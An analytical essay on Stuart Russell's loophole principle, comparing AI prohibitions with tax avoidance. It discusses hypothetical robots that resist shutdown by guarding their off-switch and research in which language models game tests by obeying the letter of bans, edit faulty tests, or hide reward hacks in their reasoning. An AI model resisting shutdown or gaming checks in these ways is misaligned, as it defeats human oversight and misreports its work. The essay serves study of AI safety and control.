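# Stuart Russell's loophole principle and its comparison with tax avoidance

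## What Russell argued and what he was answering

Stuart Russell's loophole principle is the claim that if a machine is intelligent enough and has a reason to bring something about, people will generally fail to write a prohibition that stops it. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, put it forward in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers on how people might keep control of machines more capable than themselves. He compares writing such a prohibition to writing tax law without loopholes.

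Russell came to the principle through a puzzle about a robot that has to fetch a cup of coffee. The puzzle arises only for machines of a certain design, the one that nearly all AI researchers have used.

### The standard model and the off-switch problem

Russell writes on page 9 that researchers have called machines intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them and the machine looks for the best way to achieve them. Russell calls this the standard model and finds it well beyond AI: control engineers minimise a cost function, economists design policies to maximise welfare or profit, and statisticians minimise the expected cost of prediction errors. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives two examples from AI. A problem-solving program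 receives a goal and a measure of cost, and finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a numerical reward and learns whatever behaviour promises the most of it over time. In both cases, the machine treats the objective as fully known and final, and nothing people say or do afterwards corrects it.

Russell thinks the weakness is that people are bad at stating what they want. He takes the point from Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had seen a checkers program outplay its author and who warned in 1960 that people should make very sure of "the purpose put into the machine". On page 140 of the book, Russell gives the example of a self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible. If the car took this literally, it would drive at 180 miles per hour. So the passenger adds a rule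 against breaking the speed limit. The car then accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerves through traffic to stay at the limit, and perhaps shoves other cars aside at the terminal.

Russell thinks that, with enough conditions added, the self-driving car will end up driving roughly as a good driver with a plane to catch would. This approach works because a car does only local damage and is not very intelligent, and because engineers can find its failures in simulators and in millions of test miles with a professional ready to take the wheel. With a superintelligent system acting on the whole world, they would have no simulator and no second attempt. For that case he judges it "very hard, and perhaps impossible, for mere humans" to foresee and exclude every disastrous way of reaching a given objective. The loophole principle, which appears some sixty pages later, is clearly a stronger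 version of this claim.

Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, had suggested cutting the power "at strategic moments" to stop a machine that was going wrong. Russell replies on page 141 with the example of a robot whose objective is to fetch the coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will understand that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way. It therefore has the same reason to disable its off switch as it has to open the kitchen door. Russell writes, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The same reasoning applies if the objective is to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi.

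This is the off-switch problem, which Russell calls the core of the whole problem of controlling intelligent machines (p. 196). Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, had argued that machines would have no urge to preserve themselves unless people built one in. Russell answers that nobody needs to build it in, because staying switched on is useful for almost any objective and the machine will pursue it for that reason. His argument applies only to a machine that can foresee the switch, plan around it and act on the plan, and whose objective nobody can revise.

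### Vardi's question

Russell's own proposed solution is to remove the fixed objective and build machines that are unsure what people want. The logician Moshe Vardi raised a simpler possibility, which Russell presents on page 202 of *Human Compatible* as a proposal to change the robot's goal from "fetch the coffee" to "fetch the coffee while not disabling your off-switch". According to an endnote on page 317, Russell was "rephrasing slightly" a question Vardi had asked at the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI in 2017. It would be unfair to treat the page as Vardi's considered position, since the wording is Russell's and a conference question is not a worked-out plan for safe machines.

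Still, it is a good question, because the fix takes only half a dozen words and would let engineers keep the standard model. They could go on supplying objectives as before, adding a rule wherever an objective gave the machine a reason to misbehave. If that worked, the off-switch problem would not support Russell's case for rebuilding the foundations of AI.

Russell replies that the robot would keep to the letter of the rule but violate its spirit. It might surround the switch with "a piranha-infested moat" or zap anyone who came near. Vardi's rule protects the switch, but the threat to the coffee comes from a person pressing it, and the robot can stop that person without disabling the switch.

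The rule could be amended to forbid moats, harming people, or anything that keeps a person from reaching the switch. Instead of working through such amendments, Russell turns to tax law, which people have been trying and failing to make free of loopholes "for thousands of years". He observes that a clever enough entity with enough to gain will probably find a way out of paying. The moat example shows only that one wording fails, so he needs the long record of tax drafting to extend the point to wordings in general.

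Russell wrote about any "sufficiently intelligent entity with a strong incentive to avoid paying taxes", a description that fits people and corporations and could fit a machine. The comparison also circulates in a retold version, as a remark about wealthy people and their tax bills.

Russell states the principle on page 203. He argues that if a sufficiently intelligent machine "has an incentive to bring about some condition", it will generally be impossible for "mere humans" to write prohibitions on its actions that stop it from doing so, or from doing "something effectively equivalent".

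### What the wording commits him to

Nearly every phrase in that statement limits it or stretches it, and people who repeat the principle tend to lose the limits.

"Sufficiently intelligent" sets no threshold. The phrase can hardly mean a score above some number, because Russell doubts that intelligence fits on a single scale. He points out in the 2022 essay that a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and that a chess program is the reverse. The phrase more naturally means intelligent enough to find a course of action that the rule's drafters overlooked. This reading makes the principle plausible, but it also threatens to make it empty, because any machine that stayed within a prohibition would turn out not to have been intelligent enough. The principle has content only when combined with a prediction that there will be machines able to find loopholes in even patiently and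 carefully drafted rules. On page 203, Russell supports that prediction only with the tax comparison.

The machine must also have an incentive. A coffee robot told not to repaint the ceiling will obey, because repainting it would not help with the coffee. A machine has an incentive to get around a rule when doing so would help it achieve its objective, and for almost any fixed objective this is true of a rule that protects the off-switch. Vardi's case differs from that of the car on the way to the airport because the robot gains from the result the rule is meant to prevent. The car gains nothing from frightening its passenger and does so only because nobody told it that comfort mattered.

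Russell is a little inconsistent here. In his sentence about tax, he assumes a "strong incentive" and concludes only that the entity is "likely to find a way". In the principle that immediately follows, he assumes an incentive of any strength and concludes that it is generally impossible to write rules that stop the machine. Perhaps he thought the difference too small to matter in a book for general readers. It matters for testing the claim, because a machine with only a weak incentive to get round a rule, and a difficult way of doing so, may well not try.

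Russell's word "generally" allows for exceptions. A post on the forum LessWrong, *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, retells the argument without that qualification, claiming that a machine more intelligent than people would surely "find a way around any instructions". Russell had no proof to support this stronger claim. He presents the loophole principle only as a generalisation from an analogy and two imagined robots. A few pages earlier in the book, he does prove a result about machines that are uncertain of human preferences, with the integrals in an endnote.

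Elsewhere he describes a restriction that might hold. On page 162 he considers an "Oracle", a system that only answers questions. He doubts that a firewall could contain one, because nobody has yet built a firewall that is secure against ordinary people. But he thinks designers might restrict such a system to conclusions that its information warrants, and check mathematically that the program complies. The check would cover only the system's output. Russell adds that the process that decides which calculations to run would still have an incentive to acquire more computing power and to preserve itself. The example suggests that exceptions to the loophole principle might lie in narrow properties that people can verify in a design, rather than in rules for an agent that is free to act in the world.

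By writing "mere humans", Russell attributes the failure to the drafters. He claims that people will not manage to write a watertight prohibition, not that one is logically impossible. He does not discuss in this passage whether they might do better with other machines helping them draft.

"Effectively equivalent" is the most important phrase in the principle. Without it, the principle would cover only a machine that gets the forbidden result by some unlisted route. The phrase extends it to a machine that settles for a different result that serves its objective just as well. In the coffee story, a robot that puts a moat around its switch hasn't disabled the switch, but it can fetch the coffee just as surely as if it had. A prohibition can therefore be useless even if it is never broken, so a clean record of compliance proves little. The phrase also makes the principle harder to refute, because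 Russell gives no test for when two outcomes count as equivalent. The equivalence is obvious in the coffee story, but in a more realistic case people might disagree for a long time over whether a machine had got round a rule or had simply done something else.

### Where the passage stands in the book

All of this analysis is based on one short section, "Prohibitions and the loophole principle", which has two paragraphs and fewer than 250 words. It appears in the chapter where Russell sets out his case for machines that people could prove to be beneficial. Just before it, he works through the off-switch game, a small mathematical model in which a robot unsure of a person's preferences does better by letting her switch it off, and discusses what happens as the robot grows more certain. He opens the section by admitting that uncertainty "may not be the only way" to stop a robot from interfering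 with its off switch.

The off-switch game shows that, under the model's assumptions, uncertainty about objectives can be enough to make a machine let itself be switched off. It cannot show that uncertainty is necessary, which leaves open Vardi's question of why anyone should go to such trouble if a rule would do. Russell's case for uncertainty depends on the rule failing, and the loophole principle is his reason for thinking that it will.

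The second paragraph concludes that the best way to prevent tax avoidance is for the taxpayer to want to pay, and the best way to deal with a machine that might misbehave is for it to want to defer to people. Russell is recommending that designers work on the incentive, the only condition in his principle that they can change. In a Scientific American article, he likewise calls for machines that have no purpose of their own and begin uncertain about human values, which he says avoids giving a robot a "strong incentive to disable its own off switch". The tax comparison does not show that anyone can build a machine that wants to defer, and Russell relies on the rest of the chapter for that.

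He uses the principle once more in *Human Compatible*, on page 216, to argue against the idea that legal liability would restrain a robot loyal to a single unscrupulous owner. The index lists no other uses.

Russell did not make much of it afterwards either. In the 2022 essay he again discusses the standard model, the danger that machines will take "preemptive steps" to secure their objectives, and the case for deference, but he doesn't mention the loophole principle or the comparison with tax. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, another essay he wrote after the book, also omits both, although Russell warns there that a capable machine will defend itself against any attempt to interfere with its goal. The closest he comes to the tax comparison in that essay is a footnote on an analogy he credits to Hillis, between uncontrollable AI systems and fossil-fuel corporations that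 maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future.

Both essays argue directly from the difficulty of stating objectives completely to the need for machines that are uncertain about them. That argument can stand without the loophole principle unless someone proposes keeping the fixed objective and adding rules to limit how the machine pursues it. Vardi proposed exactly that in a question that neither essay answers.

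## Why a capable machine gets around a prohibition

The robot in *Human Compatible* that builds a moat around its off-switch understands the rule against disabling the switch. It still looks for the plan with the best chance of getting the coffee, as it did before anyone wrote the rule, but it now excludes the one plan the rule forbids.

### A ban as a smaller set of plans

Let A be the set of plans a machine can come up with, and let V(a) measure how well plan a achieves the objective. A machine built on the standard model picks the plan with the highest V. A prohibition removes some set of plans, F, and leaves V unchanged, so the machine's problem becomes:

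maximise V(a) over all plans a that are in A but not in F.

The machine chooses the highest-scoring plan that the drafters didn't forbid. Their opinion of the plans affects this choice only through what they forbid, so if they overlook a bad plan that scores well, nothing stops the machine from choosing it.

Suppose people would accept some of the plans in A and not others, and let g be the acceptable plan with the highest V that the rules still permit. Leaving ties aside, the ban works if and only if F contains every unacceptable plan u with V(u) greater than V(g). The drafters can ignore unacceptable plans that score lower than g, because the machine would choose g over them. They could also raise V(g) so that fewer unacceptable plans score higher, but a prohibition doesn't do that.

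Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot has a 0.90 probability of getting the coffee if it leaves its switch alone, because someone may switch it off on the way. The probability is 0.99 if it disables the switch, 0.98 if it builds the moat and 0.97 if it locks everyone out of the room. With no rules, the robot disables the switch. Under Vardi's rule, it builds the moat instead, which lowers its chance of success by one percentage point and does not benefit the people. If the drafters also ban moats, it locks everyone out. It leaves the switch alone only if they ban that too, and even then it would switch to a fourth bad plan that had a 0.91 probability of success.

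A machine that maximises exactly will act on an advantage of only 0.01, which would justify Russell in leaving out the word "strong" when he states the principle. But real machines have to search for their plans, and one that stops at the first good plan, or for which further searching takes a lot of time or computation, might well stay at 0.90.

Greater intelligence helps a machine get around a prohibition by letting it think of more plans. The machine need not care more about its goal, such as fetching coffee, or less about rules. A list of prohibitions that covered all the dangerous plans last year may not cover the ones it thinks of this year.

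So far, the ban has been a hard constraint, which the machine always meets to the letter. Designers can instead subtract a penalty from V whenever the machine does something on the list, which lowers the value of a banned plan without ruling it out. If all three bad plans carry a penalty of 0.05, disabling the switch is still worth 0.94, so the robot disables it. Any penalty above 0.09 would deter it. But if the objective has no ceiling, as with making as much money as possible, no finite penalty is large enough for every plan. A forum post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, treats constraints and altered rewards as similar. They are similar for loopholes, since neither affects a plan missing from the list, but only a penalty can leave the machine with a reason to break the rule openly.

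Even very good drafters would almost certainly miss something if the number of possible workarounds were large. Suppose they foresee each workaround with probability 0.99, independently of the others. They then cover all of 100 workarounds with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and all of 500 with probability about 0.007.

The result of that calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Oversights tend to cluster, because a drafter who thinks of moats will probably think of fences, and one general clause can catch dozens of workarounds. If the drafters foresee either every workaround or none, they cover all 100 with probability 0.99. The probability could also be lower than 0.37. If the drafters always missed exactly one of the 100, and each was equally likely to be missed, they would foresee each with probability 0.99 but never cover all 100. The uniform 0.99 is doubtful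 too, since a capable machine may find plans so strange that the drafters had little chance of foreseeing them. The calculation also gives the drafters only one attempt, although ordinarily they can amend a rule after seeing it fail.

### Yudkowsky's version and Wittgenstein's

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the same mechanism before Russell's book and called it "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a reference site to which he contributed heavily, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. Its programmers penalize that, so it turns to cocaine, then to an unlisted drug of its own design, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to an advertising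 campaign for voluntary use. After each patch, the AI behaves well until it becomes a little more capable. Finally, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it thinks of altering people's brains directly.

The story adds to Russell's account by showing how the programmers may take the AI's good behaviour after each patch as a sign that they have finished. That behaviour shows only that F covers the plans the AI can think of so far.

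The article also gives three conditions for the problem. The machine must choose plans by their consequences, or by some comparable search, so that its reason for choosing a blocked plan also applies to similar plans. The domain must contain too many similar plans for anyone to list. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose. The designers must also be unable to state exactly what they value. A chess program doesn't need endless patches because its designers can define checkmate.

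Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, start from Wittgenstein's argument that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. They conclude that any rule is open to an unspecifiable number of readings, some of them valid but unwelcome, and that more precise drafting can't fix this. In American football's flying wedge, for example, a whole team linked arms in a V and charged. The rules permitted this and had never mentioned skill or flair, but the authorities banned it because it was dangerous and dull.

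The two arguments describe different failures. The AI that switches from heroin to cocaine doesn't need to reinterpret the ban, which clearly covered heroin and not cocaine. Badea and Artus add that even a plan the ban was meant to cover may be allowed under an odd reading of its words. They also go further than Russell by holding that an unambiguous rule is impossible in principle. Machines won't necessarily act on the odd readings, though. People also face infinitely many readings and mostly settle on the obvious one, so a machine would need a reason to prefer another, and that reason has to come from its objective.

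### Other kinds of rule

Designers could forbid everything except a list of permitted actions, and the Arbital article recommends something similar. Forgetting to list an action would then make the machine less useful rather than dangerous. But permitted actions can be dangerous in combination. A robot that may send messages and spend money can hire someone to guard its off switch. A list narrow enough to exclude every dangerous combination will also exclude most of the new plans that make a capable machine worth having. That loss may be acceptable for a machine with a narrow job.

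Designers could also forbid outcomes instead of actions. "Do not let anything stop a person from switching you off" covers the moat, the lock and many methods no drafter has imagined, so it would improve on Vardi's wording. But the robot might persuade the person not to press the switch, or arrange for another machine to fetch the coffee once the robot is off, and the drafters would have to decide whether the rule forbids either. Badea and Artus point out that with a broad word such as "harm", the machine would need to know nearly everything about what can hurt people, and its own inventions might create harms that did not exist when the drafters wrote the rule.

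A more ambitious idea is to prove that the machine keeps to a formal specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, proposes combining a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of the effects people will accept, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. Such a proof would cover plans that nobody had thought of, which no list can do. It would still depend on the model matching the world and the specification capturing what people want, so any loophole in the specification would remain. The approach looks strongest for narrow properties that people can state exactly.

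The deepest objection is that nobody will build the machine the argument describes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised it in the comments on Arbital. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximises something minus an ad hoc penalty, because the design looks "totally doomed". Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a rich space of options, whatever their designers intended. Language models strengthen the objection, because they learn from human writing, can usually explain what a rule is for, and have no fixed objective written into them in the way the standard model assumes.

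### Models that know what the rule is for

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested whether a model that understands a request will honour it. They told each model to keep as many of its gold rings, or other objects, as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". Giving one object satisfies the letter of the request. Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, although in a separate test it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one. It gave as little when it had 10,000 objects as when it had 10, and the price of the objects made no difference, which is how an exact maximiser would behave.

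Other models were more generous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally gave more than one object, yet it exploited loopholes the most in a card game whose scoring rule had the form "A and B or C". In one run it wrote out both ways of bracketing the rule and chose the one worth 90 points instead of 10. It still exploited far fewer loopholes than it could have. The experiment shows that a model can understand a request and still take the loophole. But Choi and colleagues gave the models the conflicting goal, so the experiment is weak evidence of what models pursue when nobody gives them one.

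Studies of reward hacking (scoring well on a test without doing the task it was meant to measure) use tasks closer to ordinary work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description and a program could pass only by cheating. Every version of the instructions for the shorter tasks included a ban, in capitals, on modifying the tests. With a loosely worded version, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of these tasks.

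Many of the tricks didn't break the ban. In a case very similar to the moat example, GPT-5 left the tests alone and wrote a type of value that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed.

The same study contains one of the best results for prohibitions. The strictest wording told models to stop if they found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not bend their code to fit it. Under this wording, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1 per cent, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from over 85 per cent to 33. Wording mattered less on larger tasks from real software projects, where GPT-5 cheated 66 per cent of the time under a looser prompt and 54 per cent under a strict one. When Zhong and colleagues let models end such a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54 to 9 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. In terms of the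 maximisation, this option made the acceptable plan more attractive, and on these tasks it reduced GPT-5's cheating far more than stricter wording had.

Newer models show the same pattern more sharply. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed. Five of the seven models cheated, in 467 of their 600 runs. They edited the forbidden file in only 27 of these. In the other 440, they got around the ban by changing their own code to satisfy the faulty test. They recognised the conflict in their recorded reasoning in 97 per cent of the cheating runs. The other two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never cheated in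 240 runs.

Ozer and Nti then added guidance that the specification took priority, that the model should leave a contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. Cheating stopped in all 280 runs, across all seven models. This result is evidence against the view that written rules are useless against capable models. Part of the explanation may be that the original instructions gave two conflicting goals without ranking them. Kimi K3, one of the models that cheated, openly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating runs. Besides forbidding cheating, the new guidance gave the models an honest way to succeed, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

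*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided obviously impossible tasks for this reason. It gave agents hard assignments that called for honest work and left clues to the answers where they could find them, such as a colleague's protein designs. Average cheating scores across ten categories ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to submit one's own work could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work. Both instructions appeal broadly to the spirit of the task and offer no precise wording to exploit, so the cheating that remained was more disobedience than loophole-finding.

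A ban can also name the exact exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested such bans in eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. The bans lowered the average rate of exploitation for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploitation fell almost to zero in a sales task where models could reach a quota by recording invalid sales, but only a little in programming tasks. The researchers could write such precise bans because they had planted the exploits themselves. They expect weaker effects in real use, where nobody knows every exploit, which is the difficulty Russell describes.

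Threats have mixed effects, as one would expect if penalties influence some models more than others. In a small test published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, o3 cheated on a model-training task in 10 of 10 runs, and clearer instructions did not help. Adding a threat of disqualification cut this to 3 in 10. When Ozer and Nti told some agents that a human auditor would review every change, Kimi K3's cheating fell from 57 runs in 60 to 26, while the rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed. Results are also mixed in tests of whether models follow an instruction to permit shutdown.

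The evidence on capability only partly matches the loophole principle. Phan and colleagues report that, on matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and acted on fewer of those they found. This fits the idea that a more capable machine has a larger set of plans. But Claude Opus 5.5, which is also new and capable, cheated least. Finding a workaround takes ability, but whether a model uses it seems to depend heavily on how its developers trained it.

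Training can also give language models the incentive that, according to the objection, they lack. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that exploitation rose by between 32 and 170 per cent. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested a prohibition against such training. They rewarded four small models for passing programming tests with known weaknesses. The instructions described the weaknesses and ranged from asking the models to exploit them to forbidding it. The bans delayed and reduced cheating, but all four models still learned to cheat. When told not to, they often hid the trick when writing out their reasoning, or presented it as legitimate. The ban appeared only in the instructions, and the reward included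 no penalty for breaking it, so every successful cheat was still rewarded.

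## How far the comparison with tax law holds

A taxpayer, like a model that earns its training reward by passing a faulty test, gains from every workaround that succeeds. Lawyers distinguish tax evasion, which breaks the law, from tax avoidance, which keeps to the letter of it. A shopkeeper who hides cash from the tax authority commits evasion, while a shareholder who rearranges a sale so that a lower rate applies is only avoiding tax. Russell's comparison is with avoidance, because the robot that builds a moat also keeps to the letter of its rule.

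### Mrs Gregory's six-day company

The US Supreme Court's 1935 decision in Gregory v. Helvering shows how tax avoidance works and how it can fail. Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of United Mortgage, a company that held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. United Mortgage could have given her the shares as a dividend, but she would then have owed income tax on their full value of $133,333, at rates of up to 20 per cent.

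The Revenue Act of 1928 gave her another route. Congress did not want to tax people merely because their companies reorganised, so the Act let shareholders receive shares in a new company tax-free as part of a reorganisation. In one kind of reorganisation the Act recognised, a company transferred assets to another company that the first company's shareholders controlled.

On 18 September 1928, Gregory set up a new company, Averill. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to her. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which had done no other business, took the Monitor shares and sold them. After deducting part of the cost of her original investment, she reported a capital gain of $76,008, on which the tax rate was 12.5 per cent. The arrangement saved her roughly $10,000.

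Every step fitted the statute's definition, and the Board of Tax Appeals first ruled for Gregory on that ground. The appeal court reversed the ruling. Judge Learned Hand accepted that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, but he thought a sentence could mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". The Supreme Court agreed, holding that the transfer had no business purpose and was not what Congress had meant by a reorganisation, so Gregory had to pay the tax. In effect, the court forbade her plan after she had carried it out, although no drafter had listed it as forbidden.

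Congress also tried tighter drafting. In 1934 it repealed the relief, which also hurt shareholders whose companies had honest reasons for splitting up. It restored the relief in 1951 but excluded transactions that served mainly as a device for distributing profits.

American courts went on to judge many other transactions by their substance instead of their form. Congress wrote one version of this approach, the economic substance doctrine, into statute in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose besides saving tax. Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. Britain's, which dates from 2013, covers arrangements that no one could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, given the purpose of the tax provisions. Such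 rules have weak points, since advisers can give a transaction a business purpose, but the rules don't depend on a drafter having foreseen the scheme.

Governments also require early disclosure of tax avoidance schemes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, keeps a register of "listed transactions" that it considers abusive. Taxpayers who use one of these, or anything "substantially similar", must report it, and so must the advisers who promote it. The wording is close to Russell's phrase "something effectively equivalent". Drafters can evidently write a rule that covers equivalents, provided that somebody has the authority to decide what counts as one.

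### Compliance without much choice

Much of what makes people pay tax has little to do with the wording of the law. Employers withhold tax from wages and report the amounts to the government, so workers have almost no chance to underpay. *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, puts the net misreporting rate for such income at 1 per cent in 2014 to 2016. For income with little or no third-party reporting, such as much of what sole traders earn, the IRS's estimate was 55 per cent. Individuals were projected to underpay $381 billion in 2022 by underreporting income, and the committee's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* attributes $179 billion of that to income with little or no third-party reporting.

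These are still effectively the latest official rates, because the IRS projections for 2022 assume that people behaved as audits of 2014 to 2016 returns had found. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the 2023 update, due in autumn 2025, was delayed.

The figures count against Russell's claim that the best solution is a taxpayer who wants to pay. Wage earners are probably not fifty times as willing to pay as sole traders, and some people are both. Wage earners comply because employers withhold their tax. But the figures mostly measure evasion and error. Avoidance that succeeds legally leaves no unpaid tax to count, so the figures can't be used to measure how well withholding prevents the use of loopholes.

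Willingness to comply may still matter. People reported a good deal of the income that nobody else reported for them, although fear of an audit presumably explains some of this.

In a passage on liability in *Human Compatible* (p. 216), Russell says he thinks people leave loopholes unused either because they understand the moral principles behind the law or because they lack the ingenuity to find a way round it. The withholding figures suggest a third reason, lack of opportunity. Most people also cannot afford to hire someone with the ingenuity they lack. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, note that many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. A capable machine built on the standard model would have the ingenuity without needing to hire anyone, and understanding the moral principles would not restrain it unless they affected its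 objective. The remaining restraint is lack of opportunity, which people could impose by keeping the off-switch somewhere the machine cannot reach or influence.

### Where a machine is unlike a taxpayer

In some ways, the history of tax law makes writing rules for a machine look harder than it needs to be. Legislators create many "loopholes" on purpose, to favour an industry or encourage investment, so the loopholes in thousands of years of tax law are not all failures of drafting. Tax law must also leave ordinary business alone and tell people in advance what they owe. The owner of a coffee robot has no such duties to the robot, and can forbid far more than necessary and change the rules overnight.

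But tax law's remedies depend on the state being stronger than the taxpayer. The Supreme Court ruled against Gregory more than six years after she sold her shares, and she still had to pay because she could not disable the court. A machine that gets around a rule protecting its off-switch, however, has also escaped the people who would enforce the judgment. Multinational corporations come a little closer to this case, since they can outspend a small country's tax authority and move their profits elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors drew the same comparison with corporate tax avoidance in 2025.

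Tax systems can also work despite some failures. The IRS expects to collect 86.9 per cent of the tax due for 2022, and the government can function without the rest. If a single failure could be irreversible, a prohibition on AI behaviour that worked 86.9 per cent of the time would be worth very little.

The comparison with tax law supports Russell's claim that it is hard to write rules without loopholes. It is a poor guide to what happens once a loophole is exploited, because a tax authority can usually change the law afterward, and people may not get that chance with a highly intelligent machine.

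### Replies from legal scholars

Contract lawyers long ago stopped trying to write complete rules. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the finding that people can rarely write a contract covering every contingency, because they can't foresee everything, they can't always describe or verify what they do foresee, and at some point further drafting costs more than it is worth. Designers face the same limits when they specify objectives for machines.

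Incomplete contracts still work because courts and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. She walks round a vase in her path, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that if she broke it she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind. A robot with the same reward would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need machines that can consult the norms around them. They don't think designers could write all those norms into the machine, because they vary too much with context.

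They also borrow a result from economics about incentives rather than rules. Paying teachers according to test scores encourages them to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a designer might weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed because courtesy to other drivers is much harder to reward.

This is a good reply for machines that people can still correct. It is weaker for the machine Russell has in mind, which could resist correction, because the worker considers custom partly to avoid being penalized for ignoring it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves call their suggestions for such machines more speculative.

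*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their users want them to, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. It argues that engineers no longer need to translate a few laws into code, as earlier scholars had imagined, because language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability.

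O'Keefe and colleagues contrast two attitudes to law. The "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes obeys the law only when he would lose more than he gained by breaking it. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described an "internal point of view", from which people accept a rule as a guide to their conduct. There will always be some bad men, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that nobody has to build a machine to behave like one.

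They concede a good deal to Russell. Their proposal depends on giving the agent "a strong motivation to obey the law", which is much closer to his taxpayer who wants to pay than to a better-drafted prohibition. They also accept that current training methods can't guarantee such a motivation.

Even a well-motivated agent would need a way to tell a fair reading of the law from a convenient one. One option they discuss is for the agent to predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribed judges or hidden evidence. This would have helped little in 1928, when a careful adviser could have predicted either result in Gregory's case, and some legal questions never reach a court.

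Obeying the law would not rule out avoidance either, since an arrangement that survives in court is lawful. The problem may grow as the number of agents increases. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that existing laws may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

### AI systems that search for legal loopholes

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built something close to the pure maximiser in Russell's argument. They translated a selection of tax and company laws into code by hand. Their program started with an American company that owned a patent and searched for structures that left the most profit after tax. It could set up subsidiaries abroad and license or transfer the patent.

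The researchers compared structures that did the same business in the same four countries. Without loopholes, these should all have earned about the same, but profits fell in sharp steps, and the most profitable group relied heavily on two provisions of Dutch tax law. A second program searched for what the profitable structures had in common. It found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it on to the others. This is the outline of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

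The program did not represent the purpose of the laws. But Fratrič and colleagues already knew the scheme and chose which laws to encode, so the experiment is only weak evidence that such a search would find unknown loopholes.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave language models the text of the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal for 36 known American tax schemes, but none of the steps. Of these schemes, 29 came from the IRS register. A tax expert graded the answers. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working scheme in 11 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 7. Both models date from 2024, so current models can do at least this well.

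One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of investments in which one side loses what the other gains. Congress had restricted using straddles to create tax losses, but the scheme gets around the restriction by selling both sides in the same tax year. Both sales happen inside a shared fund, and its other members put in more money between the two, so the taxpayer receives most of the loss and little of the gain. No court has ruled on the scheme, and a judge who followed Gregory might well reject it.

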